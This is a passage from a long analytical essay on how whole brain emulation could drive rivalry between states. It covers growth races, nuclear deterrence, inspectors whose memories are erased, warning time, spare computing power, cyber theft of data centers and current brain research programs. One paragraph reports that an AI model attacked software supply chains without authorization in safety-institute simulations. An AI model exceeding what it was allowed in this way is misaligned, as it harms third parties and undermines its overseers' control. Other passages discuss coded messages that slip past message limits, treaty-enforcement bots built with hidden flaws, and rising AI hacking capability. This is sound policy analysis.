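Many countries would probably want to forbid such deletion. Shulman thought they would have trouble enforcing a ban without emulated police officers, and that a ban would greatly slow their growth. Suppose two economies start out equal. One allows deletion and doubles every four weeks, while the other forbids it and doubles every five. After a year, the first is six times as large as the second. If the doubling times were 20 and 25 years, the gap after a year would be less than 1 percent. If emulation economies grew as fast as some economists predict, a country that kept its ban for a year could be unable to defend itself against one without a ban. It might abandon the ban to avoid this, or the other country might impose its own values, by force if necessary.

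In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A country could put its whole economy under copies of one AGI loyal to its leader and out-compete countries unwilling to do so. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) advise the most ethically concerned countries not to adopt rules so burdensome that they fall behind, and recommend joint action instead. They offer their propositions tentatively, and *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, written by one of the two, calls the document a working outline from an abandoned book.

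### Hanson's reply

The pressure a ban would face depends on how much more productive superorganisms are. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, an October 2011 reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson doubted that the advantage was large. He noted that small groups often share values but large ones rarely do. The parts of one brain cooperate better than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values tend to diverge, and detecting and correcting this may take a lot of resources.

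He also thought that constant resets would waste what copies learn. If one copy becomes a good engineer and another a good negotiator, merging them may not be easy. An employer who insists on a single saved state gets an all-rounder who may be worse at each job than a specialist.

Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could more easily provide most of the gains Shulman described. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Farmers have long lived under a similar threat without being devoted to a collective. Hanson conceded that copies of the same highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but he saw no reason to expect the same of a whole civilization.

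In a forum discussion of the reply, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, Shulman wrote that he did not expect emulation to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI, and that the paper explored what would follow if it did.

Hanson's points are strong objections to the idea that one superorganism would come to run the world. They matter less for war, because a military threat requires only that loyal copies control one country's weapons. Hanson warned that extreme loyalty might reduce emulations' mental agility, but a missile force does not need much of it.

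### A war in which 90 percent die

Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever attacks first completely destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. One power's inhabitants care about their own survival, and the other's are superorganisms.

In the first power, each person who considers an attack faces a 90 percent chance of death. If a person values their current life at 1 and death at 0, the attack is worthwhile only if they would value life after victory at more than 10, since 0.1 × 10 = 1, and hardly any prize is that valuable.

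A superorganism would lose the same share of its members, but it deletes and replaces members every day, so it would mainly lose the time needed to grow back. Recovering from 10 percent of its former size takes about 3.3 doublings, which is 13 weeks if it doubles every four weeks and 66 years if it doubles every 20 years. The conclusion therefore depends on fast growth as well as on unusual values. In the bargaining model, the prospect of large losses stops a declining nuclear power from attacking, and a quick recovery reduces those losses.

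The case assumes that enough hardware survives to rebuild from, since the saved states would be useless without working computers. Shulman wrote that the superorganism would construct new hardware with the spoils of war, but a strike that completely destroyed the rival might leave little to take. Retaliation that killed 90 percent of the emulations would have to destroy most of the computers they ran on, and probably many power stations and chip factories. A modern chip factory takes years to build and needs suppliers in several countries.

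It also assumes the attacker knows how bad the retaliation will be. If retaliation might destroy every computer and every saved state, even a superorganism has something to fear, though perhaps not enough to deter it. Suppose peace would leave each power with half the world's resources and victory would give the attacker all of them. A superorganism that cared only about its expected share would attack as long as the chance of annihilation was below 50 percent. One that cared about people or the places the war would destroy would be far more cautious.

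Shulman's case differs from an actual race mainly because the racing countries would still be full of ordinary people, who would decide whether to go to war. Retaliation would deter them much as it does now. The case fits a later period, when emulations run a government and make up most of its population.

Even then, other countries could change what they threaten. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* based deterrence on the ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. A memorandum from the same era, published by the National Security Archive, suggested that killing 25 percent of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. A superorganism would care much more about the industry than about the deaths, so its rivals could target computers, power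 stations, chip factories and whatever else its goals depended on. Bostrom and Shulman similarly say that if individual members do not fear punishment, legal penalties may have to target the group's goals or the people who created it.

They also describe an attack that would leave the target's economy intact. Massacring a human population destroys the economy it runs, but an attacker who broke into a country's computers could replace the emulations on them with its own and take over their production. This seems a more realistic danger than the nuclear case, because even an attacker who valued every one of its own citizens might be tempted.

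### Inspectors that forget

The same saved states could also help to keep the peace. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors partly because they would have mapped the country. Inspectors who can see enough to catch a cheat can usually see enough to help plan an attack. Shulman's solution is to send inspectors who will not remember what they saw. His protocol works roughly like this:

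1. Each government supplies copies of emulations it trusts, and the copies form a joint team.
2. The team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering. All the governments can read the program's code, and all the members can check the feeds from the team's sensors.
3. The team enters a country and searches for violations of the treaty.
4. Any member can raise the alarm independently. Messages are short and public, so that nobody can hide a code in them.
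5. The team returns to its saved state, which erases everything it learned.

The limit on messages has to be strict, because an inspector could give away a missile's position with a single code word. A country of 10 million square kilometers contains a billion squares 100 meters on a side, and there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter words, enough to give each square its own. An inspector could not reveal the position this way if the report had to be either "violation" or "no violation" and came at a fixed time.

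Emulations outside a superorganism could also serve as inspectors. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects ordinary emulations to make copies that end after a short task, and to think of this as choosing not to remember part of their lives. He suggests that the police could use such copies to search private records and report only the crimes they found.

The weakest part of the protocol is probably the computer it runs on. Anyone can read open code, but it is hard to prove that a machine in another country is running that code and nothing else. The host might show the inspectors false images, or secretly copy them and interrogate the copies. If the inspectors brought their own computer, the host could not be sure that they had forgotten what they saw.

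Resetting the copies also destroys evidence. A government could send copies with orders to raise a false alarm, and after the reset nobody could ask them what they had seen. The treaty would need a rule for disputed alarms, such as a visit by a second team. Even an honest team might never find a hidden data center, and Bostrom and Shulman note that cryptography may make some digital activity easier to conceal.

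An unequal race would make trust even harder. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots," AIs that two rivals build to enforce an agreement. If the rivals build one jointly, the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other cannot find. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and let the other inspect it, but only if it can design a good enough one. A country well behind in emulation may be unable either to find hidden flaws or to design the bot itself.

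A government without emulations it trusts has no copies to send as inspectors. The protocol could therefore restrain two countries that both had the technology, but not the race to get it first. During that race, governments would have to rely on human inspectors and their memories. Bostrom and Shulman add that AI seems more helpful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them.

### Four years that become four thousand

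The first country to succeed would have a period in which it could not be inspected in this way and did not need to fear anyone else's emulations. Anna Salamon, Shulman's colleague at the institute now called MIRI, considered how much it could do in that time. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk on their joint work (transcript released by MIRI, 2014), she used the United States' four-year lead with the atomic bomb as an example. If the leader's emulations had a speed-up of 1,000, they could do 4,000 years of work in those four years.

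Salamon offered this as a reason for hope. A country that is barely ahead may neglect safety to keep its lead, but one with thousands of years to spare could design careful precautions before it built an AGI. However, a rival could not count on the leader to spend those years on precautions, and a larger multiplier would give the rival more reason to act before the first emulation worked.

The multiplier applies only to thinking. If a share f of a project's time goes into thought and the rest into building and testing, a speed-up of s reduces the total time from T to

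T × (f/s + 1 − f).

If f is one half, even a speed-up of 1,000 makes the project only about twice as fast.

The Manhattan Project was mostly construction. It had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Of this, $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge, where most of the plants enriched uranium, and $390 million to Hanford, which made plutonium. Wellerstein calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that the plants for bomb material took some 80 percent of the money, the Los Alamos laboratory 4 percent, and other research and development another 4 percent. If the project's time had been divided like its money, which is a crude assumption, infinitely fast scientists would have shortened a four-year project by about four months.

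This probably understates what fast thinkers could do, because a better design needs less material. Wellerstein writes that after the first test in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb into several bombs of the more efficient type. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because the change would have taken too long. Designers with centuries to think might have settled on the efficient type early and needed only smaller plants.

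Fast emulations would also have to wait for ordinary computers. At a speed-up of 1,000, they would wait almost three years of their own time for a simulation that takes a day to run. In an abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon counts this as an advantage, because researchers with more time to think per calculation would rely more on theory and less on brute force. Hanson similarly expects faster minds alone to add little to economic growth. He bases his estimate that the economy would double every few weeks on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment.

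A lead would therefore help most with work that needs little besides thought, such as finding flaws in other countries' software. The leading country might be able to break into its rivals' computers long before it had any new missiles.

Salamon thought that moral objections might rule out repeatedly testing and resetting copies. She was least certain that anyone could make emulation arrive before other forms of AGI, since better computers, brain imaging and neuroscience would speed up both. She did not expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could build an AGI faster than human ones. She also suggested that potentially immortal emulations might take fewer risks than people do. Hanson likewise expects that emulations would fear the destruction of war even if they did not fear death. Both views conflict with Shulman's 90 percent case, and nobody yet knows which kind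 of emulation a government would choose to copy.

### Outgrowing a rival instead of attacking it

Bostrom and Shulman think a country might prefer not to attack while war would still bring it heavy losses. In a discussion of access to resources in space, they suggest that a race to grow to overwhelming military dominance is more likely than an immediate attack. Once one side had that dominance, it could coerce the other with few losses of its own.

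Bostrom and Shulman also worry about how often wars would happen. If emulations running 1,000 times as fast as human brains fought one major war for every 50 years they experienced, a war would start every 18 days. A human who lived to 80 would have to survive about 1,600 of them. They conclude that people would need a far more stable peace than any in history.

Loyal copies could make that peace harder to keep. Mutinies and revolution helped take Russia out of the First World War in 1917. A government that could reliably keep its people from turning against a war would lack that check. Bostrom and Shulman list this among the dangers of better coordination.

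## Work of 2013 and 2014 on warning time, spare computing power and computer security

The more computers are available when the first country gets an emulation working, the more it could do with a short lead. Whether rivals would try to stop it depends partly on how early they saw it coming. Several works from 2013 and 2014 addressed both points. They also discussed whether the owner of those computers could keep other countries out of them, a question earlier writers had mostly left aside.

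### Which obstacle falls last

Emulation becomes possible only when the scan, the model and the computer are all good enough, so its date depends on which of the three is ready last. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that the order in which they arrive determines how much warning everyone gets.

If scanning or computing is slowest to develop, researchers will be able to emulate small brains first. Bostrom's sequence is a roundworm, a honeybee, a mouse, a rhesus monkey and finally a person. After the roundworm, the brains differ mainly in size, so outsiders could estimate when a human emulation would follow. If the brain model is slowest to develop, researchers might have full scans and fast computers for years and produce only the equivalent of an unconscious brain having a seizure. The emulation would wake up once somebody fixed the last error, and even people who had followed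 the work closely might not have known the day before how many errors were left.

A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book, explained why such a jump is possible. Most technology improves gradually because people design it piece by piece, but an emulation would copy a finished design. The participant compared this to picking the lock on a store of advanced nanotechnology, where better and better lock picks would yield nothing until one opened the door.

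The order also affects the size of the first lead, as Hanson had argued in 2008, because computers keep getting cheaper while researchers wait for a scanner or a model.

| Last obstacle to fall | Warning for rivals | First lead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Long, because animal emulations come first and early human ones are slow or very expensive | Small |
| Scanning | Fairly long, because researchers can emulate any brain small enough to scan | Large if computers are already cheap |
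| Neuroscience | Possibly none | Large if computers are already cheap |

### A forecast from 100,000 imagined futures

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate how likely each order was. His program generated 100,000 random futures. For each one, it picked the level of detail an emulation would need, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the price of computing that eventually leveled off. Serious scanning research began at some point in the next 30 years and took about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The neuroscience began at the same time, but its length had a standard deviation of 30 years.

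In a fifth of the runs, computers never became good enough for emulation. Of the runs in which emulation arrived, 2.4 percent had it before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Computing power was the last obstacle in 56 percent of runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

Sandberg warned that these results largely repeat his own guesses in another form. He also ran the model with other assumptions about the price of computing, and the results changed a lot.

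| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Usual last obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, progress levels off | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | Computing power (56%) |
| Older data, progress levels off | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Steady exponential progress at the slower long-run rate | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | Computing power |

A government could therefore get opposite answers from the same model about whether it would get a warning. The simulation also leaves out how governments react to one another. In a race, they would probably spend far more than $1 billion. If the price of computing halves every two years, a budget 100 times as large removes the computing obstacle about 13 years earlier. Money speeds up neuroscience less, so a race would make it more likely that neuroscience is the last obstacle and that success comes suddenly.

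### What a million dollars would buy

Sandberg uses "overshoot" for the number of emulations that $1 million worth of computers can run when emulation first works. He chose that amount because an emulation at roughly that price starts to compete with a human worker.

If computing power comes last, the overshoot must be between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford one emulation. $1 million buys a thousandth of an emulation if the project's whole budget is $1 billion, and one emulation if the budget is $1 million. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, there is no such limit. The most typical of those runs have an overshoot below 1,000, but in the top quarter it reaches several billion, and in the top tenth it reaches 10¹⁶. The highest figures come from runs in which the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take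 them.

The table shows what these figures would mean for a government with $10 billion worth of computers.

| Overshoot | Emulations the government could run at once |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1 billion | 10 trillion |

The government could also run fewer emulations at higher speed, as far as the hardware allowed. Electricity might limit the number of emulations. In most of Sandberg's runs, an emulation uses much more energy than a brain, and in some, one emulation needs more electricity than the whole world produced when he wrote. But when neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, and is met late, emulations use very little energy, so electricity would not limit their number in the most sudden cases.

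*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, gives a rough estimate that one emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. At about $25,000 per chip, $10 billion would be enough for 10 to 40 emulations. If the neuroscience and scanning were ready tomorrow, the first owner would have something expensive and not very useful. If they were ready in 20 years and computing had halved in price every two years, the same money would be enough for 10,000 to 40,000 emulations. The memo calls it unclear whether scanning or neuroscience will take longer, but spare computing power would have time to build up in either case.

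### A visible race and a sudden one

In the earlier example of the bargaining model of preventive war, no offer could satisfy a state that expected to lose 20 percentage points of its chance of victory in one year. If computing power is the last requirement for emulation to be met and the same loss takes ten years, the state loses about 2 points a year. This is well below the threshold of about 8, so its rival can compensate it as the loss occurs.

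One advantage of a sudden breakthrough is that rivals cannot attack in advance to prevent a success they do not expect. Sandberg thought a breakthrough in neuroscience might come when most people believed the field was stuck and not worth watching. The danger would begin once rivals found out, because they might have only weeks to decide what to do about a country with millions of emulations. If they had suspected something earlier, they might have attacked a project that was far from success, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

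The most dangerous order may be the one in which scanning is developed last, which came up least often in the simulation. Animal emulations would already have proved that the models worked, and cheap computers would be available. Large scanning centers take time to build and are hard to hide. Rivals would know that a big shift in power was coming and would have a target and time to prepare an attack.

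Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had opposed delay for a similar reason in 1994. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, with less confidence, that it would help to scan brains before anyone fully understood them, because more emulations could then exist at the start. By this reasoning, the safest order is scanning, then neuroscience, then computing power. The world has been moving away from that order, since computers have become much cheaper since 2014 while scanning and neuroscience remain unfinished.

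### Stolen computing time

Eckersley and Sandberg's warning about stolen computing time depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg considered emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to their processors' time.

A country that takes over a rival's computers and runs its own emulations on them adds to its workforce and reduces its rival's. Suppose two countries each run a million emulations, and one of them captures 10 percent of the other's remaining computers every week. After ten weeks it has about 1.65 million emulations and its victim has 350,000. Some of the new copies can work on hacking, so the theft may speed up. The attacker would get the computers intact, and the victim might not know who had taken them, whereas an army that conquers a province usually damages it and cannot hide what it has done.

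*Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum thread about the paper, singles out a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins" as intriguing and disturbing. If attackers always won, a government could not rely on good defenses. It could strike first, which would make both sides quicker to attack. It could cut its computers off from outside networks, but then its emulations could not easily sell their work abroad. Or it could threaten to bomb a thief's data centers, which would work only if it could identify the thief.

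Fast emulations would leave little time to correct a mistake. Emulated attackers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 11 months during an eight-hour meeting of human ministers.

### Hacking in 2026

In 2014 Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively mentioned arguments that owners might be able to keep such computers secure. AI has since made hacking much easier to automate. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that AI models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the leading models could do with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase each year. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have already exceeded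 the February trend.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, describes tests of an OpenAI model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite."

AI models' success in tests may overstate how easily an attacker could get into a national emulation project. AISI also runs the models against simulated networks to see whether they can carry out a whole attack unaided. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that these networks, unlike well-defended real ones, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws. Physical isolation does not give complete protection, however. Stuxnet reached the centrifuge controls at Natanz even though they were not connected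 to the internet.

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), cyberspace has inherent vulnerabilities and gives attackers an overall advantage, but people made it and can adapt it. The paper also describes the effects of cyber capabilities as low in impact and reversible. That would no longer hold with emulations, because nobody can take back a stolen saved state.

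Hacking ability also spreads quickly. In 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. AISI's tests show that the gap has since narrowed, although AISI cautions that these models may not match the latest jumps. In September 2026, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models. A government that discovered such an attack on its emulation project might blame a rival that had never ordered it.

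Attackers do not always win, but if AI keeps getting better at hacking at the current pace, no government could be confident of keeping a capable rival out of a large data center. That would weaken the more hopeful half of Eckersley and Sandberg's argument.

### Openness and secrecy

Eckersley and Sandberg thought that making emulation technology open would make it safer if owners can secure the computers that run emulations, but might be more dangerous if those computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They leaned toward the first view and tentatively recommended open science and open-source software.

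Openness would reduce the main motive for preventive war. If every capable country had the same scanning methods and brain models, none could gain a large lead from a secret discovery, and each could estimate how close the others were. They would still compete to own the most computers, but a lead in computers is easier to see and takes longer to build. The risk is that anyone able to break into a data center would also know how to run emulations on it. If data centers were secure, a published design would be of little use to a group without its own computers.

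Secrecy depends on computer security too. A secret project has to keep its design on a computer, and a state with good hackers might well steal it. Several governments could then have the design without knowing who else did, and each would have reason to suspect the others. So if computers are insecure, secrecy may not prevent a race between major powers. It would mainly keep the technology from smaller groups that could steal computing time but not a closely guarded design. Governments might reasonably publish their scanning methods and models while protecting the scans and saved states of particular people, which would contain their secrets as well as their skills.

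### Bostrom on rival states

Bostrom wrote about superintelligence in general and treated emulation as one route to it. He expected governments to take over any project on their territory that seemed close to success. A powerful state might try to obtain a foreign project by espionage, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, and might destroy one it could not obtain, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. In a winner-takes-all race, the side falling behind might launch a desperate strike, and the leading side, expecting this, might attack first. Bostrom warned that a "surgical strike" against the project alone could set off a larger conflict.

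He thought intelligence agencies could watch emulation projects more easily than AI projects, because emulation needs a lot of equipment and many kinds of specialists. He wrote that AI research needed only a personal computer, but the leading AI projects now fill enormous data centers. He also thought that agencies might miss the signs if respected scientists had come to regard the subject as hype, or that political leaders might ignore the agencies' warnings. Roosevelt, for example, doubted that the atomic bomb would work even after the Manhattan Project had reached its full size.

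Bostrom inferred from the lead times in earlier technology races that one project could win outright even if another was close behind. In his example, the leader reaches human-level AI six months before its rival. The leader then needs nine months to get its AI to drive most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It therefore finishes three months before its rival's AI starts to drive most of its own improvement. The same could happen with emulations if they quickly became better at improving their own software and hardware.

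Bostrom also described a model in which teams choose between speed and safety. In it, five teams always take more risk than two, and the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that openness between rivals can reduce the danger when a small lead does not decide the winner. Bostrom was considering machines that might escape human control, and he thought most of the expected harm from competition would come from neglected precautions rather than fighting. If emulations were sane and well tested, fighting would account for a larger share of the danger.

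Bostrom proposed that states agree early, before anyone knew who would win, to share the benefits. They could promise, for example, that if one country's output ever exceeded 90 percent of the world's, the excess would be divided equally among everyone. Rivals who believed this would have less reason to attack, but Fearon's commitment problem makes such promises hard to believe. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defense technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Bostrom also noted that many people care about rank, and that only one country can be first, however much wealth there is to share.

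In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) examined what developing the technology responsibly would require. He proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy, because their moral status is uncertain. According to the publisher's announcement, *Can software suffer?*, the paper also deals with the risk of human extinction. Moral rules of this kind could affect a race, because a country that gave virtual animals the same protection as real ones might emulate fewer mice and monkeys, and those experiments would warn other countries that human emulation was near.

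Writers on emulation have also linked it more directly to war. An advantage to striking first could drive an arms race before any emulation exists. Once there are many emulations, inequality, power struggles and new forms of prejudice could make war more likely.

### Emulation as a step toward AI

Bostrom considered AI the more powerful technology in the long run, so he expected a country that won the race for emulation to face another race for AI. The winner could use its lead to work on AI safety. In a larger version of Salamon's argument, he calculated that emulations running 100,000 times faster than human brains could spend 50,000 years of their own time on this work during a six-month lead. But if several countries had emulations, he expected the new race to reduce the chance that anyone would learn to control AI before it was built. The total risk would be the sum of the risks from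 both transitions, and he thought it very unclear whether that was lower than the risk of going straight to AI.

Emulation research might also produce AI before it produced an emulation. Bostrom calls AI that borrows from the brain without reproducing a whole one "neuromorphic," and thought it would probably be less safe than AI designed from scratch. Its builders could copy parts of the brain they did not understand, and the result would not have human motives by default. Participants in a 2011 workshop put the chance that neuromorphic AI would come before emulation at 85 percent. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can make a whole emulation without first making partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. A rival's brain program could therefore shift the balance of power without producing an emulation, and inspectors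 who looked only for emulations would miss it.

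## Government brain research and the state of emulation, 2013 to 2026

Several governments fund large brain research programs, and some of that work would help anyone who wanted to emulate a person. But there is little public evidence that any state is speeding up work on emulation because of a rival. The contest over brain technology that American and Chinese officials describe is mainly about implants.

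### What the large programs are for

The United States launched the BRAIN Initiative in 2013 to develop better tools for studying the brain and, eventually, treatments for its disorders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs much of the work. The NIH program's budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, according to the BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) gives a total of $429 million for 2026. One of the program's two funding streams then ran out. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* put the resulting drop for 2027 at $195 million, unless Congress replaced the money.

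Part of this rise and fall follows a schedule that Congress set in 2016. But Congress also cut the program's regular funding by about half in 2023 and kept it flat for the next two years. A government that believed it was in a race to develop brain emulation would probably not have done that.

IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* gives the purpose of MICrONS as improving machine learning by finding out what algorithms the brain uses. Its sponsor, IARPA, funds research for American intelligence agencies, which makes the project look more suspicious at first. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* describes the plan to reverse-engineer one cubic millimeter of brain. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, then cut up the same tissue and mapped its wiring. They published the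 results and data in 2025.

The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, two thirds of it from the EU. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who conceived it, wanted to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's management and narrow aims. The project then shifted from a single simulation toward brain atlases and computing tools that any laboratory could use.

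China put its own brain project into its five-year plan in 2016 and began funding it on a large scale in 2021. Its planners describe the project as one body with two wings. The body is basic research on how the brain produces thought, and the wings are treating brain disease and developing brain-inspired AI.

| Program | Sponsor | Money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN Initiative, since 2013 | US government, mainly NIH | $321 million in 2025, $429 million in 2026 | Research tools and treatments |
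| MICrONS, from 2016 | IARPA | $100 million in total | Better machine learning |
| Human Brain Project, 2013 to 2023 | European Union and member states | About €600 million in total | At first a simulated human brain, later shared research tools |
| China Brain Project, since 2016 | Chinese government | About 3.1 billion yuan ($480 million) for the first projects of 2021 | Understanding thought, treating disease, brain-inspired AI |

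None of these programs set out to copy a particular person. The Human Brain Project came closest, but even its original plan was to model a typical human brain, which would not have given any government copies of its best engineers. Brain-inspired AI is even further from copying a person, because its designers borrow a principle, such as the way neurons strengthen their connections, and do not need to match any real brain.

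### Rivalry over implants

In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) that the institutes used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry." It did not describe the weapons. Anyone sending the institutes goods covered by American export rules now needs a license, which the department presumes it will refuse. In press reports summarized by CCAS, an Indian research group, a senior American official named gene editing, enhancement of human performance and "brain machine interfaces" as Chinese military interests, but not emulation.

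In 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described a Chinese national effort to merge AI with neuroscience, including brain mapping, and recommended that the US government monitor it through published sources. A 2024 CSET study by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, examined Chinese research on uses of brain-computer interfaces other than treating patients. These devices let a brain and a computer exchange signals directly.

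China has since made these devices a national priority. Its five-year plan, released in March 2026, lists them as a core future industry alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion (Dawn, *Expert hopes China will embrace brain-computer tech in 3-5 years*, 2026). The government's annual work report also included them among its key future industries for the first time (Beijing Review, 2026). The same month, China became the first country to approve an implanted interface for commercial use.

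The American response came in September from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created. Its staff wrote in *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (NSCEB, 2026) that whoever leads in interfaces will have a strategic advantage in health, the economy and national security. They suggested that soldiers might one day control swarms of drones by thought, and that treating brain data as a strategic resource could help a country develop AI. In a press release, NSCEB (2026) called China's emerging lead a "strategic risk." In *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry*, Bettelheim (2026) quotes the commission's chair, Senator Todd Young, as saying that China was moving such technologies "faster than the United States can."

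This wording describes a race, though the paper does not necessarily represent the commission's official position. The staff wanted quicker approval of medical devices, insurance coverage for them, and better databases, rather than emulation. Their closest proposal to emulation was a digital model of neural circuits that would predict how brain tissue behaves, so that engineers could make implants last longer.

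Competition over implants could still help emulation by accident. Schons thinks the main obstacle to emulation is a shortage of recordings from living brains, and implants make such recordings. So far, implants record from only a tiny part of the brain, and many fail within a year.

### Shared maps

Brain mapping has been unusually open. In 2023 the NIH began its BRAIN CONNECTS program with 11 grants worth about $150 million over five years, and the program's teams have collaborators at more than 40 institutions around the world, according to NINDS, the NIH's neurology institute. Researchers have also put complete maps of fruit fly brains online, where laboratories in any country, including China, can use them.

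*Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes Davi Bock's plan to make high-speed electron microscopy available to researchers who lack access to it. Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images used to make the first complete map of an adult fly brain.

Governments lose little by this kind of openness while brain maps have little military or commercial value, so it does not show how governments would behave later. Physicists published their discoveries about nuclear fission freely in 1939, but American physicists had largely stopped by the end of 1940.

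### How much of a brain anyone can record, map and run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even when everyone in the neighboring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software is counted. By comparison, the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

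Progress since the 2008 roadmap has been substantial but uneven. The table shows how far researchers have got with the five animals that Zanichelli and colleagues cover.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About half | About ten complete maps |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80 percent | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
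| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Most of the brain, but without reliably separating single neurons | Complete |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million | 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | Very small areas, in patients | Less than a millionth of the brain |

The recordings are more limited than a reader might assume from the percentages. The usual method makes neurons glow when they are active, and a microscope that covers nearly the whole brain of a zebrafish larva takes only about one picture a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Researchers usually have to hold the animal's head still, and most recordings last minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future, because physics limits how much light or how many electrodes a living brain can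 take.

Mapping does not have this problem, since a dead brain can be scanned slowly. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map, published in 1986, to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to map and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace, which would raise these figures, but AI software has recently reduced tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. Storage is also a problem, since a detailed scan of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and a scan of a human brain more than 2,000 times as much.

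Electron microscopes still reveal little about the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers hope to learn rules for inferring a neuron's behavior from its structure by studying small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply those rules to mammals. Nobody has yet shown that this works, but if it does, a mouse or human emulation would not require a recording of every neuron.

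Computing is now the least difficult of the three tasks. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven chips with fast links between them. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, a small fraction of those in a large AI data center. The estimate would be much higher if an emulation had to track the chemistry inside each cell.

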